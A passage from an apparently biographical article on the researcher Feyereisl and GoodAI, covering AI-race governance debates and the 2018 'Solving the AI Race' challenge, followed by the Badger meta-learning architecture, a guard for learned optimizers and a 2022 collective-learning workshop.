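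A careless team that moves two steps per round is one step ahead of a reciprocator after the first round. The reciprocator then drops its precautions too, but the gap stays the same, so the careless team wins the whole prize unless its AI causes a disaster. When the prize was large, teams that always ignored safety came to dominate under a wide range of conditions. This is a problem for a plan that relies on building trust through small exchanges, because one early act of good faith can lose the race. Han and colleagues suggest measures that affect how fast teams can develop AI, such as excluding careless teams from shared knowledge.

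### Should anyone try to avoid the race?

GoodAI and the Institute held a second workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017. The report by Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership lists 14 participants, among them Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, another Cambridge institute. Feyereisl neither co-wrote the report nor took part in the workshop, so the report's arguments should not be attributed to him.

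Rosa and colleagues question whether avoiding a race is the right aim. They write that competition is natural, helps people focus and brings out the best solutions. A compromise among all the competitors might be too weak to achieve anything, and alarm in the media might lead to excessive regulation. It might therefore be better to manage or guide the race.

They also doubted that a winner-takes-all race had begun. They assumed that companies were competing over gradual improvements in narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks), and that a race for self-improving general AI might follow in about 15 years. A company that makes a mistake in the competition over narrow AI can usually recover, and the case for managing that competition is strong. The benefits of competition are a much weaker argument if the first mistake could be final. Rosa and colleagues seem to accept this, because they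 wanted a future in which "it needs to be okay to come second".

The 2017 work suggests that developers use a thought experiment called the veil of ignorance. They would choose the rules while assuming that somebody else will build the first general AI, which should lead them to choose rules that are good for everyone. But a team that believes it is ahead has little reason to accept that assumption.

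A different objection concerns the word "race". Two of the Tokyo participants consider the risks of race rhetoric, as well as those of an actual race, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which they wrote by mid-November 2017. The risks include cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater danger of conflict. They look for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Their concern applies to the Prague post, which one of them had signed months earlier. Telling developers that whoever is first will gain a decisive advantage may make them speed up, even if it is meant as a warning.

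GoodAI was in an awkward position to give this warning because its mission was to reach general AI quickly. Rosa and colleagues list that aim among the motives that can set off a race.

Since then, the argument over rhetoric has mostly been about the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, describes how American companies used the fear of China to seek government contracts and lighter regulation. It quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the story of a race between the two countries for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also raises the possibility that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

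This does not remove the Prague group's concern, which was mainly about companies and developers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage dismissing much of the US–China story but accepting that there is a race to general AI, mostly among companies headquartered in the United States.

### The second round of the General AI Challenge

GoodAI used the workshops to prepare the second round of the General AI Challenge. The round's working title was "AI Race Avoidance", which GoodAI changed to "Solving the AI Race" after the Tokyo workshop. The Institute helped define the round, but Feyereisl's part in it is unknown.

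The second round ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, 194 people or teams from 41 countries registered and sent in 59 entries. That was far more entries than in the first round, probably because the second asked for written proposals, while the first had asked mainly for working agents.

Five judges scored anonymous entries from 0 to 3 on their likely impact, feasibility, acceptability to the people involved, ethics and novelty. According to GoodAI, they were Danit Gal of Keio University, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, Virginia Dignum of TU Delft, the investor Rodolfo Rosini and Rosa himself. In the Prague post, Afanasjeva and colleagues had described a second stage, in which industry leaders would judge at least the ten best entries. GoodAI mentions only the panel in its account of the results, so perhaps no one tested whether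 companies would adopt the proposals.

The judges divided $15,000 among six entries. The three top entries, as Worley (2018) lists them in *Solving the AI Race Finalists*, won $3,000 each:

- Kesavan Athimoolam's proposal for mitigating the problems of the race
- Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's classification of global solutions to AI safety
- Ehrik Aldana's theory of international coordination on AI

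Three runners-up received $2,000 each. David Klimek proposed a framework for managing risk, Gordon Worley argued for self-regulation, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers.

The judges concluded that none of the entries was a complete and robust solution. In *Solving the AI Race finalists*, Rosa (2018) called the round a first stage for collecting diverse ideas and promised that later work would test their robustness. Five of the prize winners discussed their proposals at a conference in Prague that August, but GoodAI's list of results includes no third round.

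Evidence from 2026 weakens the claim that the first developer will gain a decisive advantage. In January, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that Chinese laboratories would probably follow an American breakthrough closely. The Austrian institute oiip similarly describes openly available models catching up with the leading ones within months. This suggests that the leader is not yet out of reach, but a few months could still be decisive if a system began to improve itself very quickly. The cooperation proposals look too modest compared with what some researchers now want. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, was calling for a slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Early steps toward cooperation can also draw political criticism. Transformer reported that conservatives accused the US senator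 Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials when he appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI rules.

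## Collective learning research and later roles

After the 2017 work on the AI race, Feyereisl's published research returned to the design of learning systems. His page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists three papers from after 2017, all written with colleagues at GoodAI. Two describe AI systems made of many small parts that exchange information. The third is about making learned training methods more reliable.

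Feyereisl is one of 13 authors of the earliest paper, *ToyArchitecture* (Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues, March 2019). *ToyArchitecture* presents a system with layers of units called Experts. Each Expert in the bottom layer receives a small part of the incoming data and learns which patterns occur there and in what order they tend to appear. It passes its results to the next layer, where Experts cover larger areas and longer periods. Most of this learning is unsupervised, but the researchers decided in advance what data each Expert could receive and how many states it could distinguish, and they designed its learning method themselves. With its next architecture, Badger, GoodAI hoped to automate the design of the learning method too.

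### How Badger learns to learn

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means using experience of many tasks to get better at learning new ones. For example, an ordinary program might learn to read one alphabet from thousands of examples, while a meta-learning program would practise on many alphabets until it could learn a new one from just a few.

Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2019), in *BADGER*, apply this idea to an agent that contains many "experts", or small decision-making units. Feyereisl is the last of the nine authors. All the experts follow the same policy, a rule for turning what an expert receives and remembers into new messages and new memories. They resemble a team whose members share one handbook but keep separate notes. In symbols, expert $i$ computes

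$$(h_i',\, m_i) = \pi_\theta(h_i,\, x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is what it receives, $h_i$ is its memory, $h_i'$ is its updated memory and $m_i$ is what it sends to the others. The policy $\pi$ has adjustable numbers $\theta$, which are the same for every expert. Learning happens in two loops:

1. The inner loop is the agent's lifetime, in which $\theta$ stays fixed. At each step the experts exchange messages, once or several times, and update their memories. Feedback, such as a reward or a measure of error, arrives as one more input.
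2. The outer loop runs over many lifetimes and many tasks. It adjusts $\theta$ so that agents adapt to new tasks faster.

The outer loop adjusts $\theta$ to find a good policy, and the inner loop updates the agent's memory. Once the outer loop has found a good policy, $\theta$ stays fixed and the agent learns only through messages and memory.

Sharing a policy keeps the search manageable. Suppose the policy has 10,000 adjustable numbers and each expert stores 500 in its memory. A hundred experts then store 50,000 numbers, but training still has to find only 10,000. Researchers can add an expert by copying an existing one, without retraining. But experts with the same memories and inputs all do the same thing, so Rosa and colleagues had to make them differ, for instance by giving them random starting memories or different inputs.

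### The guessing game

The main experiment was a game in which the agent guessed several hidden numbers and received a measure of its error after each guess. In one version, three experts had to find three numbers, but only one received the error, so it had to pass the information on.

The agent's learned strategy depended on what the outer loop rewarded. When only the last guess counted, its guesses swung back and forth until they hit the target at step 20. When training rewarded speed, its guesses moved towards the target as directly as possible and stayed there.

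Rosa and colleagues also varied how many numbers the agent had to guess. An agent trained on three numbers did best with three, but with more or fewer it still beat chance and guessing the average for every number. After more training, with three to six numbers and five to 40 experts, the agent kept some of its skill on up to ten numbers, the most they tested.

Training took 300,000 batches of practice problems. It had to begin with a stage in which the labels that experts use to address each output rarely changed, because without that stage the agent got stuck on the lazy strategy.

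These results show that an agent can adapt while its policy stays fixed, but the problem is very easy for standard search methods. Rosa and colleagues call their tests "toy-tasks". Their largest prototypes had about 100 experts, and they expected the policies to fail outside the tasks used in training. Their next steps include showing that patterns of activity among the experts, rather than the policy of a single expert, solve the tasks. The whole architecture depends on this claim. They also list gradual learning, the subject of the General AI Challenge's first round.

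They also estimate that the outer loop could multiply the computing needed for training by 100 to 1,000. They reply that a single long search would be worthwhile if it made everyone's later training 5% faster. At the upper figure, about 20,000 later training runs of ordinary size would be needed to save as much computing as the search used, and the guessing game results don't suggest a saving of that kind. They have a better answer to people who expect similar modules to emerge inside one large network, which is that this approach might need even more computing.

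### Workshops and grants

GoodAI took these open questions to outside researchers. According to GoodAI's *Internal Badger Workshop Summary*, participants at the first meeting asked when a group of agents is better than a single system, and why communication works well in neural networks but not necessarily in Badger. A second online meeting followed, which GoodAI described in June 2020 in *Workshop on Collective Meta-Learning and the Benefits of Deliberation*.

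A larger workshop on meta-learning and multi-agent learning took place that August. GoodAI (2020) reported more than 60 participants and 19 talks, with speakers from organisations including Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI. Feyereisl and Rosa opened the workshop with an introduction to Badger and announced a $300,000 fund for research that could improve the architecture. Feyereisl also helped organise the Badger seminars, a series of discussions with grant recipients and other researchers.

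### What the 2021/22 roadmap kept from 2016

In June 2021, GoodAI (2021) published a research roadmap for the following year, signed by the "GoodAI Team". Its four topics were learning to learn, lifelong (gradual) learning, open-endedness, and generalisation to unfamiliar problems.

GoodAI has kept the central idea of the 2016 framework, that an agent should build new skills on old ones, and now distinguishes two ways of doing this. A compositional skill remains a working part of the skills built on it, as walking does in a walk to the airport. A transformational skill helps the agent acquire another skill but can then disappear. For example, someone who learned to cook from books could still cook after losing the ability to read. The distinction matters for testing because removing an old skill should break the new one only if the old one is compositional.

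In its 2021 roadmap, GoodAI dropped the ordered list of skills, which it calls its "previous research roadmap". It argued that an agent will eventually exhaust any fixed set of tasks, or at least those at a useful level of difficulty, and should therefore invent its own goals. GoodAI only partly abandoned guided learning, since it still wanted to train its agents on "human-like gradual curricula".

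The July 2021 seminar, held online and in Prague with Feyereisl among the participants, produced one concrete proposal for inventing tasks. GoodAI's *Badger Seminar Summer 2021 Summary* (2021) describes a program that proposes a new task and counts how many tasks in a reference set the agent can improve on with a little training. It then trains the agent on the new task and counts again. If the count rises from 12 to 18, the new task has a value of 6. GoodAI notes that this would take a lot of computation. People would also still have to choose the reference set, so the proposal shifts the problem of the fixed list to that set and doesn't fully remove it.

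The division of labour between people and machines changed too. Under the 2016 plan, researchers would redesign the agent or its lessons after each failure. In the main branch of the new plan, the outer loop searches for a better way of learning. Another branch, Manual Badger, uses hand-coded experts and has no outer loop.

Several other variants deal with practical limits. In Attention Badger, every expert can exchange information with every other, so the computation required grows with the square of their number. Going from a hundred experts to a thousand raises the number of pairings from 10,000 to a million. Cellular Automata Badger avoids this by placing the experts on a grid where they communicate only with their neighbours.

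GoodAI had once hoped to distribute its milestones among outside researchers, and the grants gave it a way to do so. The roadmap places most of the funded projects under one or more of the four topics and relates them to Badger's principles. This is a little like the AI Roadmap Institute's plan to translate different research plans into a common vocabulary, but GoodAI did it mainly for projects it was funding.

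GoodAI says little about safety in the roadmap. It calls the general AI it wants to build "safe", mentions the AI race in passing, and suggests that community research could help prevent a monopoly on AI, but it does not list safety among the agent's properties. In 2016, Rosa and Feyereisl had argued that an agent with familiar skills would be less likely to invent a harmful strategy. That argument is harder to make for an agent that also invents its own goals, and GoodAI does not offer another.

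### A guard for learned optimizers

Badger needs a learned way of learning that keeps working over a long lifetime. Feyereisl's last paper listed on dblp concerns a simpler version of this problem. An optimizer adjusts a neural network's weights during training. The standard optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples. A learned optimizer is itself a neural network, trained to propose the adjustments. It often works faster than SGD for the first thousand steps or so, but then stalls or makes the network worse, and it may fail completely on unfamiliar problems.

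Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, combine a learned optimizer with SGD. Their guard starts both from the same weights and lets each take ten steps. It then measures the average error of each result on ten fresh batches and continues training from the weights with the lower error. Ten steps are necessary because a learned optimizer tends to raise the error at first, so checking after every step could reject it too soon.

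The team tested the guard with an optimizer that had learned to train a small network on handwritten digits. On the same task, the unguarded optimizer led at first, but its error began to rise after about 1,000 steps. The guard detected this and switched mostly to SGD, and the combination did at least as well as either method throughout. An earlier guard by Heaton and colleagues also prevented the rise in error, but lost much of the learned optimizer's early speed.

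The new guard's error on unfamiliar data began to rise after 20,000 steps. Vítků and colleagues suspect that ten batches were too few. When the error is already very low, random differences between batches can be larger than the difference between the two methods, so the guard may choose the wrong one. Their proof that the method converges on the best solution doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped error function and that the guard compares the two methods on all the data. For other error functions, they prove only that the method converges on a local minimum.

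The guard is practical when a reliable hand-designed method exists. It would be harder to use in Badger's inner loop, where the feedback need not be a proper error measure. An agent pursuing a goal it has just invented may have no standard method to fall back on and no agreed way to compare results.

### From Cells to Societies

Collective learning arises from many simple units or agents communicating with one another. It was the subject of a workshop on 29 April 2022 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. GoodAI announced in its *Open Call for Papers for 2022 ICLR Workshop on Collective Learning* (2021) that its researchers would organise the event with Mark Sandler and Max Vladymyrov of Google Research and Jitka Čejková of the University of Chemistry and Technology in Prague.

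*From Cells to Societies* (ICLR, 2022) sets out the workshop's premise that cells, brains and societies all learn through local interactions, often without any goal for the system as a whole. Most AI systems instead optimise one fixed measure designed by people. The organisers asked what collectives offer besides size, where goals come from, and whether some things cannot be learned by optimisation. Badger falls between these approaches because its experts learn by exchanging messages, but its outer loop optimises a measure chosen by its designers.

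Feyereisl gave the introduction and closing remarks and announced the best poster. He also took part in the panel discussion with Michael Levin, David Wolpert and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, probably as moderator, since the abstract names only the other three.

GoodAI's *Building for Intelligence* (2022) summarises the talks. Levin described how cells solved problems long before brains existed, and how they begin to act as a whole once they share stress. Richard Watson argued that a system can adapt without natural selection if the connections between its parts give way a little under strain. Repeated disturbances then let the system settle into new arrangements, and it gradually picks up patterns from these arrangements.

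Wolpert's example was the flash crash, a sudden market fall in which many simple trading programs produce very complex behaviour. In its notes, GoodAI calls this "empirical proof of the power of collectives". The crash shows that simple parts can have surprising effects together, but it is hardly evidence that they learn anything useful.

Agüera y Arcas challenged the premise at the workshop, reporting that LaMDA, a Google language model, had passed a test of understanding that another person can hold a false belief. In its notes, GoodAI took this to suggest that language models alone could be enough for general AI. The progress of large language models since then has made that view more plausible and GoodAI's case against single large systems harder to defend.

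### Roles after 2018

At the time of the workshop, Feyereisl was still a senior research scientist at GoodAI, and his interests included learning to learn, complex systems and collective learning. He may have joined the company in February 2016. Its profile on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle quotes a researcher called Jan who started that month, after years abroad and a chance meeting with Rosa in Seoul. The profile gives no surname, but the details fit Feyereisl's time in South Korea. If this is him, the "Honza" who went to NIPS with Rosa in 2015 was probably someone else.

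The latest dated examples of Feyereisl's work are the April 2022 workshop and the paper on learned optimizers, which appeared that year at ICML, another major machine learning conference. dblp, last updated on 22 November 2025, lists no later publication, and no dated source lists a role for him after 2022.
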